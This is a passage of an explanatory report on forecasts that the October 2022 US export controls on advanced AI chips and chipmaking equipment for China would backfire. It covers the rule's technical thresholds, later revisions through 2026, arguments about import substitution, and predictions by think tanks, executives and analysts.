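# Forecasts that the October 2022 chip export controls on China would backfire

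## What did the October 2022 controls do, and what would count as backfiring?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips used for artificial intelligence, and of the machines, parts and expertise needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the restrictions as a single rule. The United States had previously cut off particular Chinese companies, but this rule applied to the whole country, including civilian buyers.

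Critics soon predicted that the controls would backfire. They argued that China would build its own chip industry faster and that American firms would lose the market positions that made the restrictions possible. They also expected allies to resist and US-China relations to worsen. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes two camps in the continuing debate. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November, and others argue that tighter controls would only speed China towards self-reliance. The AI company Anthropic and its allies in Washington want tighter controls while the American lead in computing power lasts.

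### How an advanced chip comes about

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre products. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics as the three market leaders in this software. All three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though Mentor belongs to the German group Siemens.

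The finished design goes to a factory, or "fab", often one run by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. The fab builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed and inspects the result. The industry sorts fabs by process node, a manufacturing generation labelled in nanometres. Smaller numbers indicate newer generations, but they are no longer physical measurements.

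Each of those steps needs its own chipmaking equipment. The printing step, lithography, uses either deep ultraviolet light (DUV, the older method) or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, the newer one). In 2022, only the Dutch company ASML made EUV machines. American firms were strong in deposition, etching and inspection. The machines depend on parts such as precision lasers and mirrors. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022) that often a single firm in the United States or an allied country makes the part. Many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days, so a fab that has bought one still depends on the seller.

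A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. By October 2022, the United States had been using its chokepoints against China for about four years, mostly one at a time. It first stopped American firms from selling chips to the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. When Huawei turned to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, Washington responded with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In 2018 it had also persuaded the Dutch government not to license the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to Chinese fabs. Other Chinese buyers could still get nearly any chip they wanted, and some passed chips on to barred buyers. CSIS gives the example of a Chinese military university that Washington barred from buying Intel's high-end processors in 2015. It kept building supercomputers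 with those processors, which shell companies supplied. Such evasion is much of the reason BIS stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian customers.

### Four layers, and a ban on American help

The controls begin with the chips themselves. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needs a licence for China if it passes two limits at once. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its links to working memory. And its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must reach 4,800:

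$$\text{TOPS} \times \text{bit length} \geq 4800$$

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers exactly meets the performance threshold of 4,800 (300 × 16), as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, then the main chip used for AI training, scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and had a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both thresholds for control. BIS reviews most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which makes the licence requirement close to a ban. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, so it had the most to lose.

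The limit on link speed meant that the rule covered chips designed to be wired together in data centres but not those in game consoles. It also made the rule easy to get around. Within weeks Nvidia had cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, renamed the chip the A800 and offered it to Chinese customers.

The second layer of the controls covered design software and foreign factories. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from designing equivalents of the banned American chips and having them made in Taiwan. Under new foreign direct product rules, a chip above the two limits fell under US law wherever it was made, if the chip or a major component of the plant that made it was the direct product of certain American software or technology. Every advanced fab used American equipment, so the rules reached all of them. CSIS noted that a Chinese designer could keep using old or pirated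 design software but could no longer have an advanced AI chip made abroad. For 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist, including the supercomputer maker Sugon and the AI company SenseTime, BIS applied the foreign-product rule to much weaker chips too.

With foreign fabs closed to them, Chinese designers would have to turn to fabs at home, and the third layer restricts the equipment in those. It has two parts. One is a list of machines that need a licence for any buyer in China. All of them are deposition tools. One entry, for instance, covers machines that can fill an opening narrower than 40 nanometres, and more than five times as deep as it is wide, with tungsten or cobalt and leave no gaps. The other part concerns the destination. Any item under US export rules, down to a spare valve, needs a licence if the seller knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese fab whose products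 pass one of these limits:

| Kind of chip | Limit |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Non-planar transistors, which rise off the surface of the silicon, or a node of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometre half-pitch or less |
| NAND (flash storage) | 128 layers or more |

A seller of chipmaking equipment or related goods also needs a licence if it does not know what the fab makes. When an American or allied company owns the fab, BIS promised to judge applications case by case, without the presumption of denial. Sheehan pointed out that BIS did not extend the equipment ban to machines made abroad, so Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could keep selling until their own governments acted. The two governments agreed to do so in 2023.

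The fourth layer is meant to counter China's likely response, which is to build its own chipmaking equipment. Any item under US export rules needs a licence if it is for developing or producing such equipment in China. CSIS judged that the American advantage was by far the most durable at this chokepoint.

The controls also require "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the country) to get a licence before supplying or servicing equipment for a Chinese fab above the limits, even when the equipment has nothing American in it. Within three weeks of the controls, Sheehan reported that leading equipment firms had stopped all servicing at Chinese fabs.

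### How the rules changed after 2022

The forecasts were about the October 2022 controls, but BIS has revised those controls several times, and not always to tighten them. The outcomes by December 2026 resulted from the original rules and all the revisions together.

- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed limit and with it the A800's way out (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). A chip now needed a licence if its "total processing performance", in effect the old product of speed and bit length, reached 4,800. It also needed one at 1,600 if it packed enough performance into each square millimetre, and Export Compliance Daily lists a lower tier that began at 2,400 for less dense chips. A companion rule added more kinds of equipment.
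- December 2024: BIS restricted further equipment and wrote new foreign direct product rules, with the purpose, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) summarised it, of keeping US technology out of China's advanced chip production. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside an AI chip, without which the chip cannot work at full speed.
- April to July 2025: The government told Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had built this chip to fit under the 2023 limits (148 × 16 = 2,368, just short of 2,400). In July the government relented and said that it would grant the licences.
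- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a new, higher limit, provided that they were already on sale in the United States (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure that BIS had capped at 4,800 in 2022.
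- November 2026: An interim final rule, in force since 19 November, covers remote access. Sellers need a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that provides companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, and that Chinese designers have fewer ways to use foreign fabs. The H200 licences were still in place in early December.

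### Why people working on AI risk had a stake

Some people who worried about a backfire were mainly concerned about AI itself. They were interested in compute governance, which means steering or limiting AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained that chips are easier to control than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy. Advanced chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers, and two people cannot use the same one at once. Heim imagined a registry of everyone holding more than 5,000 of them, and export rules that let chips go only to countries willing to enforce safety standards. These measures could not be enforced on China, or anyone else, if they could get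 advanced chips from a supply chain that the United States and its allies did not control. A backfire would therefore shorten the period in which compute governance could work, which Heim already expected to be limited because more efficient algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given AI system needs.

### Costs, failures and backfires

In this report, a backfire is an outcome worse for the controls' own aims than if they had never been imposed. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain and make advanced chips for military and surveillance uses. According to the text of the rule, China's ability to produce such chips itself was contrary to American interests. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who presented the rule, described a broader goal. She said the United States had once been content to stay somewhat ahead in these technologies but would now "maintain as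 large of a lead as possible" (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

The controls would backfire only if they left China further ahead, or the United States further behind, than if BIS had done nothing. Much of what people call backfire is milder. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment, found that American firms were losing market share in China, a cost that a government may knowingly accept. It also reported that Chinese military institutions were still buying small batches of Nvidia's banned H100. That is a partial failure, because the controls did not stop what they were supposed to stop, but China was no better off than if the chips had stayed on open sale. Lost sales would become a backfire if, as CSIS warned could happen, they shrank American firms' research budgets enough to hurt their competitive position.

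Growth in Chinese chipmaking is not by itself evidence that the controls backfired, because China was funding its own chip industry long before 2022 (its main state investment fund dates from 2014) and nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without the controls. Sheehan expected devastating effects on China in the first one to three years and still deep effects in years four to ten, when alternative suppliers would start to appear. He thought the outcome beyond a decade was deeply uncertain. As of December 2026, the controls are just over four years old, so it is too early for some of these forecasts to have failed.

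### Four predictions and how to test them

The most common prediction, and the least well defined, is that the controls would speed up China's self-sufficiency, meaning its ability to make the chips it needs without foreign suppliers. The degree of self-sufficiency can differ between phone processors, AI chips and lithography machines. The prediction would gain support if Chinese fabs, using mostly Chinese machines, supplied AI chips in the quantity and quality that Chinese developers wanted, sooner than China's progress before 2022 suggested. Evidence against it would include those developers still choosing to smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, or Chinese fabs being unable to expand without imported tools. A rise in Chinese firms' share of the home market is weak evidence, because banning the leading seller raises everyone else's share even if nobody makes more chips. China could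 also make a larger fraction of its own AI chips and yet have less computing power in total, which would set back one American aim while advancing the other.

The prediction of weaker chokepoints concerns the rest of the world as much as China. Companies can remove American parts from their products to avoid US jurisdiction, a practice known as designing out. Sheehan cites satellites as a precedent. After Washington restricted their export, the American share of world exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. A similar fall in the American share of chipmaking equipment, or an advanced fab running without American tools, would support the forecast. If chipmakers everywhere still order equipment for new fabs from the same few firms, and a US licence denial still stops a project, the chokepoints have held. Announcements of plans to design out American parts should be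 treated as weak evidence until a company ships a product.

To judge whether the controls strained alliances, the useful evidence is what allied governments do, because their officials had reasons to complain in public whatever they meant to do. Refusing to match the American rules, or letting domestic firms take orders that American firms had to turn down, would confirm the prediction. An ally that adopts its own restrictions at real expense to its companies, and keeps them when the United States loosens its rules, is evidence against it. BIS itself held that multilateral controls work better than unilateral ones, so a lasting split would directly weaken the controls.

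Worse rivalry is the hardest of the four to attribute to the controls, because relations were already deteriorating. Retaliation that Beijing explicitly tied to the chip rules would be evidence that the controls contributed, as would a refusal to discuss AI risks for as long as the rules stood. It would be evidence against this if the two governments negotiated about AI while the controls remained in force, or if relations changed in response to tariffs and Taiwan but not to changes in the chip rules. BIS never listed good relations with China among its aims, so a colder relationship is in itself a harmful side effect. It would be a backfire if it left the United States less secure against the military uses of AI that the controls were supposed to hold back.

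## Why might cutting off chips strengthen China's chip industry?

The prediction that the controls would speed up China's self-sufficiency rests on import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones. Governments have often pursued it by using tariffs to keep imports out while local producers learn to make the goods. A foreign government's export ban protects those producers in much the same way.

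Chinese designers of AI chips seemed to need a cutoff of foreign chips to win customers. Gregory Allen, who wrote the October 2022 CSIS analysis, laid out this reasoning from critics of the controls before answering it. The designers could not win customers at home because chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD were faster, and they could not catch up without customers. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million, so a company with few buyers cannot afford to design new ones often.

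A ban gives Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. A data-centre company that can no longer get Nvidia's chips buys the best Chinese chip it can find, even if that chip is slower and costs more to run. The payment helps fund the next design, which is better and wins more orders. Chinese AI companies suffer for some years, but Chinese chip designers grow into an industry that might never have emerged if Nvidia had kept selling to China.

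Software could make the effect larger. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software platform, and a customer who leaves Nvidia must solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves. No single customer has much reason to solve them while Nvidia's chips are on sale, but a ban gives every customer it cuts off a reason to do so, and they can share the work. Allen noted that a rival platform could then take sales from Nvidia outside China as well. He thought fear of this was part of the reason Nvidia's share price fell in September 2022, when investors knew about the coming limits on chip sales but not about the rest of the controls.

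In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Saif Khan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. The Chinese government gave its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. If a ban on all foreign chips redirected just a tenth of $200 billion to Chinese firms, they would gain $20 billion, more than they got from the subsidies. But the October 2022 controls covered only the most powerful chips, which Allen described as a small part of total demand, so they redirected far less money than a general ban would have.

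### Designers, factories and toolmakers

Sheehan explained how more revenue for chip designers could lead to better factories (fabs) and better chipmaking machines. Chipmaking involves what he called co-engineering, in which buyers and sellers give each other feedback and refine their products together. A fab struggles to improve unless it works with good designers, and a toolmaker struggles to improve its machines unless good fabs buy them.

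Before the controls, the best Chinese companies had little reason to buy from each other. Most advanced designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, so they did not use the weaker fabs at home. Those fabs bought foreign machines whenever they could, which left Chinese toolmakers without the customers they needed to learn from. According to Khan's 2021 paper, Chinese companies could design chips for the 7-nanometre node, but Chinese fabs had reached only 14 nanometres. Government money had done little for equipment and materials, the weakest part of the supply chain, which received only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies. Fabs received 65 percent and designers 17 percent.

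Every advanced chip that American firms sold to China made Chinese AI more capable, but it also kept China dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off later. Sheehan described a long-running debate in Washington over whether to damage Chinese capabilities now or keep that leverage for the future. A ban uses up the leverage. It leaves Chinese designers, fabs and toolmakers with only each other to work with, and once they can manage on their own, threatening to cut them off has little effect.

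Sheehan had warned of this danger before October 2022. He thought the Biden administration knew of it and was betting that losing foreign parts and expertise would hurt Chinese firms more than being forced to cooperate would help them, at least for the foreseeable future. Expertise mattered because engineers build up much of their skill over decades and cannot put it in a manual. Many American, South Korean and Taiwanese engineers had taken well-paid jobs in China's chip industry, but the new rules could remove only those who counted as US persons.

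### A warning from 2020

In February 2020, more than two years before the controls, Carrick Flynn warned against restricting AI chips before restricting the equipment used to make them. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET paper, he expected that restricting chips first would lead China to invest in factories, replace the imported chips and erode the supply-chain advantage of the United States and its allies.

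Flynn thought chipmaking equipment was different because it is much harder to replace. American, Japanese and Dutch firms together had 94 percent of the world market. Governments already restricted some of the machines, but this had led to little import substitution, which he attributed to the difficulty and expense of building them. For chips, he recommended only narrow controls on particular uses and particular users, such as the military. The United States could then continue exporting to everyone else and keep its influence over what China did with AI.

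Flynn cited the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer as evidence. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors to China for the machine, so its builders used a Chinese processor, the SW26010, instead. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it held the title for two years. Flynn concluded that the ban had given China's processor industry valuable experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

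### What the Intel ban did

Much of this account is wrong. The ban dates from February 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) put four Chinese institutions on the main US trade blacklist: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors to build the Tianhe supercomputers at those centres, and US officials believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. TaihuLight was at the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which the ban did not cover. BIS added the Wuxi centre to the list only in April 2021, in a rule in the Federal Register (2021) that also added the Shanghai centre that designed the SW26010.

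TaihuLight's builders had also chosen a Chinese processor without any push from Washington. Michael Feldman, writing for TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, judged in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016) that the embargo probably had no effect on the timetable, because the machine was already due to receive the new chip. He noted that the same developer had used an earlier ShenWei chip in a supercomputer in 2011, and insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) traces the ShenWei family back to at least 2006. Flynn's revenue figure looks high for this machine too. In his September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra put the whole project's cost at about $280 million, including the building and software, so the processors can have brought in only part of that.

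A better case for Flynn's argument is Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which the ban did cover. It relied on Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that do the heaviest calculations alongside the main processors. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* describes a plan to install a newer version and have the world's first supercomputer above 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) in 2016. The ban ended that plan. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, September 2017) reported that a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, would replace the Intel parts. The upgrade was about a quarter complete by then, and HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) gave November as the expected finish. WikiChip, an online reference work on processors, describes the Matrix-2000 as a chip for this one supercomputer.

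On those dates, the ban delayed China by about a year, slightly reduced performance, and lost Intel a customer for its accelerators. This is a small-scale example of Sheehan's trade-off. The substitution was incomplete, though, because Allen reported that the university kept getting banned Xeon processors through shell companies. Such evasion weakens both the ban and the import-substitution argument, because Chinese designers gain no protected market if their customers can still get the foreign chip.

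The ban also influenced Chinese policy beyond Guangzhou. Dongarra described the new attitude as "Anything but from the US" and reported a government plan for a machine of 1,000 petaflops with no American chips. Feldman also thought the embargo had led to a more concerted effort to make such processors in China. But these were state projects, and a government that wants a supercomputer for weapons research or prestige can pay for a chip that no company would choose to buy. The episode is therefore better evidence that a ban redirects public money than that it creates a commercial market.

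These corrections don't undermine Flynn's point about equipment. Dongarra lists the SW26010 as a 28-nanometre chip from a Chinese fab. According to Khan, mass production at that node requires either EUV or immersion lithography, the advanced form of DUV, and only Dutch and Japanese companies sold immersion machines that fabs could use for it. Flynn had found one source that named SMIC as the chip's manufacturer. SMIC was China's most advanced chipmaker and bought much of its equipment from the United States. A Chinese fab could hardly have made TaihuLight's processors without imported machines, though the director of the Wuxi centre presented the computer as a triumph of homegrown processors.

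### Restrict the factories, keep selling the chips

In April 2020 Khan and Flynn published a fuller plan, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. It advised the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. It also advised them and their allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes, but not for its military or for state surveillance. It added that broader controls on chips might be unwise until the equipment controls had limited what Chinese fabs could make. Until then, Chinese customers would keep buying from foreign chipmakers and have little reason to support domestic ones.

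Khan and Flynn estimated the effect from an industry database of the world's fabs. Chinese companies owned 15.2 percent of global capacity, measured by the number of wafers (discs of silicon) that fabs can process each month. Most of those wafers carried old types of chip with relatively few transistors, so Khan and Flynn also calculated a quality-adjusted share, based on the number of transistors that fabs can make each month. By this measure, China had only 3 percent. They projected that equipment controls would reduce China's share of wafer capacity to 10.6 percent and its quality-adjusted share to 0.2 percent.

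The projection depends on demanding conditions. All three countries would have to refuse licences for equipment that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below, with lithography machines as the highest priority, and the machines already in China would have to wear out. Khan and Flynn assumed they would, because foreign toolmakers would stop repairing them and Chinese companies could not repair them well enough. The 0.2 percent figure is what remains once every Chinese-owned fab at 45 nanometres or below has gone, so it describes complete success and does not measure how likely that was. The starting figure of 3 percent is also rough, because Khan and Flynn counted each site as if it made only the most advanced chips it could make or planned to make.

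They did have a precedent in Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was still fitting out a new $6 billion fab when the United States imposed strict controls on it in 2018. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff at once, and the company halted operations. But a fab that is already running and has spare parts in store could hold out for longer than a half-equipped one.

Equipment controls might even set back co-engineering in China. Khan argued in 2021 that if China's advanced fabs closed, fewer Chinese engineers would gain the relevant skills and Chinese toolmakers would lose local customers. The critics expected those toolmakers to gain customers, because fabs that could not buy foreign machines would have to buy Chinese ones. The outcome depends on whether the fabs can stay open while they replace foreign machines, some of which have no Chinese equivalent.

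Khan expected China to respond to controls with larger subsidies, more recruitment from foreign firms and perhaps more hacking. He therefore saw a danger in restricting lithography alone, since China could then put billions of dollars a year into that one problem while importing everything else. If the allies restricted every kind of machine that China could not make, China would have to solve all the problems at once and might decide that importing chips was easier.

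Keeping China dependent on imported chips could also help with AI governance. Khan proposed that sellers report who was buying AI chips in China and other countries of concern, and how many. The United States and its allies could then cut off buyers who developed AI unsafely or for military use. This would work only while China needed imports, so banning sales to every Chinese buyer risked giving up lasting influence over Chinese AI for a temporary lead.

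### Allen's reply

On 1 September 2022 it became public that the US government had ordered Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. It had announced nothing about equipment, so for five weeks the United States seemed to be doing what Flynn had warned against. Allen called the critics' reasoning "sound" as a response to this policy. But he argued that the controls of 7 October added three further restrictions, which would keep Chinese designers from producing the chips to fill their new orders.

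If a Chinese designer won the customers Nvidia has lost, it could not use foreign fabs, but it could still try pirated design software and a Chinese fab. Huawei had announced a plan for an all-Chinese supply chain that year. But the bans on American machines, parts and maintenance would still limit what a Chinese fab could make, however much money the designer had. Allen pointed to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, which similar US rules had forced out of the market for several years. Huawei was rich and wanted HiSilicon's chips, but no fab could legally make the advanced ones.

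This is a good answer to the objection against a ban on chips alone, but a less complete answer to Khan and Flynn. They wanted chip sales to continue until China's fabs had lost capacity, whereas BIS restricted chips and equipment on the same day, when those fabs still had their machines. Allen acknowledged that Chinese companies, anticipating the controls, had also been buying equipment far faster than expected demand for chips could explain. He could not yet tell how much difference these stockpiles would make.

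The equipment controls were also narrower than the ones in the 2020 projection, because for processors they applied to fabs at 16/14 nanometres or below, not at 45. Khan's later paper offers some support for that choice. He expected controls at 16 nanometres and below to remain effective for longer, because China was already developing tools for 28-nanometre production but was making no comprehensive effort to develop them for the smaller nodes. But Khan and Flynn note that fabs use immersion lithography machines for everything from 45 nanometres down to 7, so a fab that bought one for permitted 28-nanometre chips might use it to make restricted ones. The October rules did not stop the Dutch and Japanese companies that sold these machines. Allen himself listed the cooperation of allies among the problems that Washington still had to solve.

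### What if the factories cannot keep up?

A ban could increase Chinese designers' sales even if it shrinks the market. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese customers buy 100 AI chips a year, 5 of them from Chinese designers. A ban then halves the market to 50, because some customers buy fewer chips or none, but the Chinese share rises from 5 percent to 60 percent. Chinese designers now sell 30 chips, six times as many as before. The other 20 are foreign chips that are either still legal or smuggled.

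This assumes that Chinese fabs can make 30 chips. If a lack of equipment limits them to 10, sales stop there, whatever the demand:

$$\text{domestic sales} = \min(\text{market} \times \text{domestic share},\ \text{factory output})$$

Here the market and the domestic share describe what customers would buy if supply were no obstacle. With 50 chips, 60 percent and a limit of 10, the formula gives 10. If the supply of foreign chips stays at 20, the three cases compare as follows:

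| Illustrative case | Chinese chips | Foreign chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| After the ban, fabs meet demand | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After the ban, fabs can make only 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Chinese designers' sales double even in the last case, so growth in sales cannot settle the dispute. If their sales would have reached 10 without a ban, the ban has gained them no extra sales. China also has fewer AI chips than before in both cases after the ban, which is what Washington wanted in the short term.

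The assumption about factory output matters most. Once output limits sales to 10 chips, more demand would not increase the number sold. If the domestic share were 30 percent, demand would be 15 chips, but the fabs would still deliver 10. Scarcity might let designers charge more for each chip and spend the extra money on better designs, but they could not use it to buy machines that nobody would sell them.

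The critics expected the limit on China's chip production to rise. In their account, the revenue from 10 chips helps pay for Chinese tools, which make 15 chips the next year and 30 a few years later. Allen expected the shortage of machines and parts to prevent that growth. Who is right depends on how long the stockpiled equipment lasts, how good Chinese tools become, and whether foreign toolmakers keep selling to China, perhaps after removing the American parts from their machines.

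## Who predicted a backfire in 2022 and 2023, and how precisely?

Between September 2022 and the end of 2023, analysts, executives and Chinese state media forecast that China would become self-sufficient faster, American companies would lose sales, foreign companies would build supply chains without US technology, and the US and Chinese economies would separate further. Few said when this would happen or what evidence would prove them wrong.

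### Are chips like missiles?

The earliest forecasts came shortly before the controls. By mid-September 2022, Washington had told American toolmakers that it would restrict machines for making chips below 14 nanometres. Bresnick and Sher responded on 16 September in ChinaFile, an online magazine. They expected broad bans on older equipment to hurt American toolmakers, which used their Chinese revenue to pay for research. They also expected Chinese fabs to buy from other foreign suppliers unless allies joined in. They thought leading chipmakers might build new fabs without American technology if Washington pushed too hard.

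They cited estimates that the restrictions could affect 25 to 30 percent of sales at Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker. *China faces its 'Sputnik' moment* (Inquirer, 2022), a Reuters analysis from the following month, reported that the company earned roughly 30 percent of its revenue in China. The estimate therefore amounts to losing nearly all its Chinese business, even though the October 2022 controls still let it supply many Chinese fabs that made older chips.

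Bresnick and Sher did not expect a Chinese breakthrough. In July 2022, the research firm TechInsights had reported that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with tools designed for 14 nanometres and above. Bresnick and Sher questioned whether SMIC could make such chips at scale with few enough defects, and wrote that this advance "may very well be its last". In 2015 the Chinese government had set a target of making at least 70 percent of the chips the country needed by 2025. By their account, in 2022 China controlled less than 1 percent of design software and of chipmaking tools and materials.

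A commentator in Fortune (2022) was less confident that the controls would hold China back. China had decided to build nuclear technology, space technology and hypersonic weapons at home whatever the cost, and had succeeded. The commentator thought export controls might strengthen its resolve to do the same with chips, and might only slow it down.

Bresnick and Sher quoted Mao Zedong, who said in 1958 that the American embargo had forced China to find its own solutions, and noted that China went on to build missiles and nuclear weapons without Soviet help. But those weapons programs, like the Tianhe-2 upgrade, were state projects that did not have to cover their costs. A chip factory has to make millions of nearly flawless chips at a price that customers will accept.

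### A timetable from 2022 to 2032

Sheehan published the most precise forecast, a timetable in stages, on 27 October 2022. The controls would have devastating effects in the first stage, which would end by about October 2025. As Chinese firms used up their stockpiles, they would probably have to use less advanced chips than the rest of the industry. In the second stage, from roughly 2026 to 2032, China would probably begin to find other sources of equipment and components.

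Sheehan thought those sources would more likely be foreign companies that designed American parts out of their machines than Chinese suppliers. He cited reports that companies had begun planning for this after the earlier restrictions on Huawei, and that building a fab outside the reach of those rules might take four to six years. Smaller allied countries rely more on trade with China and do not see themselves as competing for dominance. Their companies would at least want to be subject only to their own government's veto, not Washington's as well.

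Sheehan thought that if Chinese chip designers, fabs and toolmakers survived the early years, they might emerge strong and free of American control after more than ten years. He did not say how likely this was.

The first part of this timetable would look wrong if Chinese fabs moved on to newer process nodes before October 2025. If Chinese machines replaced the American ones by 2032 while foreign toolmakers kept using American parts, Sheehan would be right that China found other suppliers but wrong about who they were.

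### Other policy analysts

Jon Bateman, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie and a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, wrote about the controls in *Foreign Policy* in October 2022. Geopolitical Economy's *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise*, a hostile account of American policy, quotes his view that Washington's mindset "all but guarantees a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling". *Where the chips fall*, from the University of Technology Sydney, adds that he thought the restrictions would likely spread to biotech, manufacturing and finance. These are forecasts of Washington's behavior, and they could all prove right without the chip controls having backfired. Bateman also had a position to defend, because he had published a plan for a more cautious decoupling in April 2022 and thought that supporters of that approach had lost the debate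 inside the administration.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, carried several warnings in January 2023. In one, *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease argued that countries cannot easily turn supply chains into weapons. They were responding to the many commentators who believed that the United States could exploit its position in the chip industry much as it had used the dollar to freeze people and governments out of the financial system. CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023) describes the controls as a risky gamble because no other country had joined them and foreign sellers might replace American technology.

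CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) made the plainest forecast of the three, calling key elements of the policy "likely to backfire". It argued that the United States was giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. Scharre, writing as CNAS's vice president, made a similar argument that year in *To Stay Ahead of China in AI*, published in *TIME*. He expected the controls to limit Chinese companies' ability to train the most advanced AI models, but saw a risk that they would hasten China's chip independence.

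Scharre argued that if the limits stayed fixed while chips improved, the controls would cover more of the market each year. In 2023 they covered only a small part of the more than $400 billion worth of chips that China was importing annually. Growing coverage would give foreign suppliers more reason to design out US technology and Chinese data centres more reason to pick domestic suppliers that no foreign government could cut off. Like Khan and Flynn, he preferred to keep selling to Chinese companies for commercial use and to refuse sales for military use.

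Two later forecasts repeat much of this. East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (June 2023) predicts that China would move faster and might build too many factories for older types of chip, which would cut into American revenue. It adds that no country could yet make chips or equipment entirely without US technology, but that this might remain true for only a few years. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (October 2023), from the think tank ITIF, objects mainly to the controls on chips, and less to those on machines that China could not replace. It predicts that China would become self-sufficient sooner and would probably retaliate. ITIF had some benefit of hindsight, because China had restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron that May, and Huawei was already selling a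 phone with a 7-nanometre Chinese chip.

### Citi, ASML, Nvidia and Bill Gates

Within a week of the controls, economists at the bank Citi wrote that the break in technology ties "could serve as China's Sputnik moment in innovation". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States greatly increased its spending on research, so the comparison implies a surge in Chinese spending on chips. But in January 2023 a Bloomberg story in The Edge Malaysia reported that China was pausing costly subsidies for its chip industry. That is evidence against an immediate surge, though Citi set no date, so later spending could still prove the forecast right.

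In the same story, an interview, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that if Chinese companies could not buy foreign lithography machines, they would develop their own. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said. He reasoned that the laws of physics are the same in China and that pressure would make Chinese engineers redouble their efforts. Wennink was more specific than most about the outcome, since he was talking about machines that could rival ASML's. But "ultimately" has no end date, so no delay could prove him wrong.

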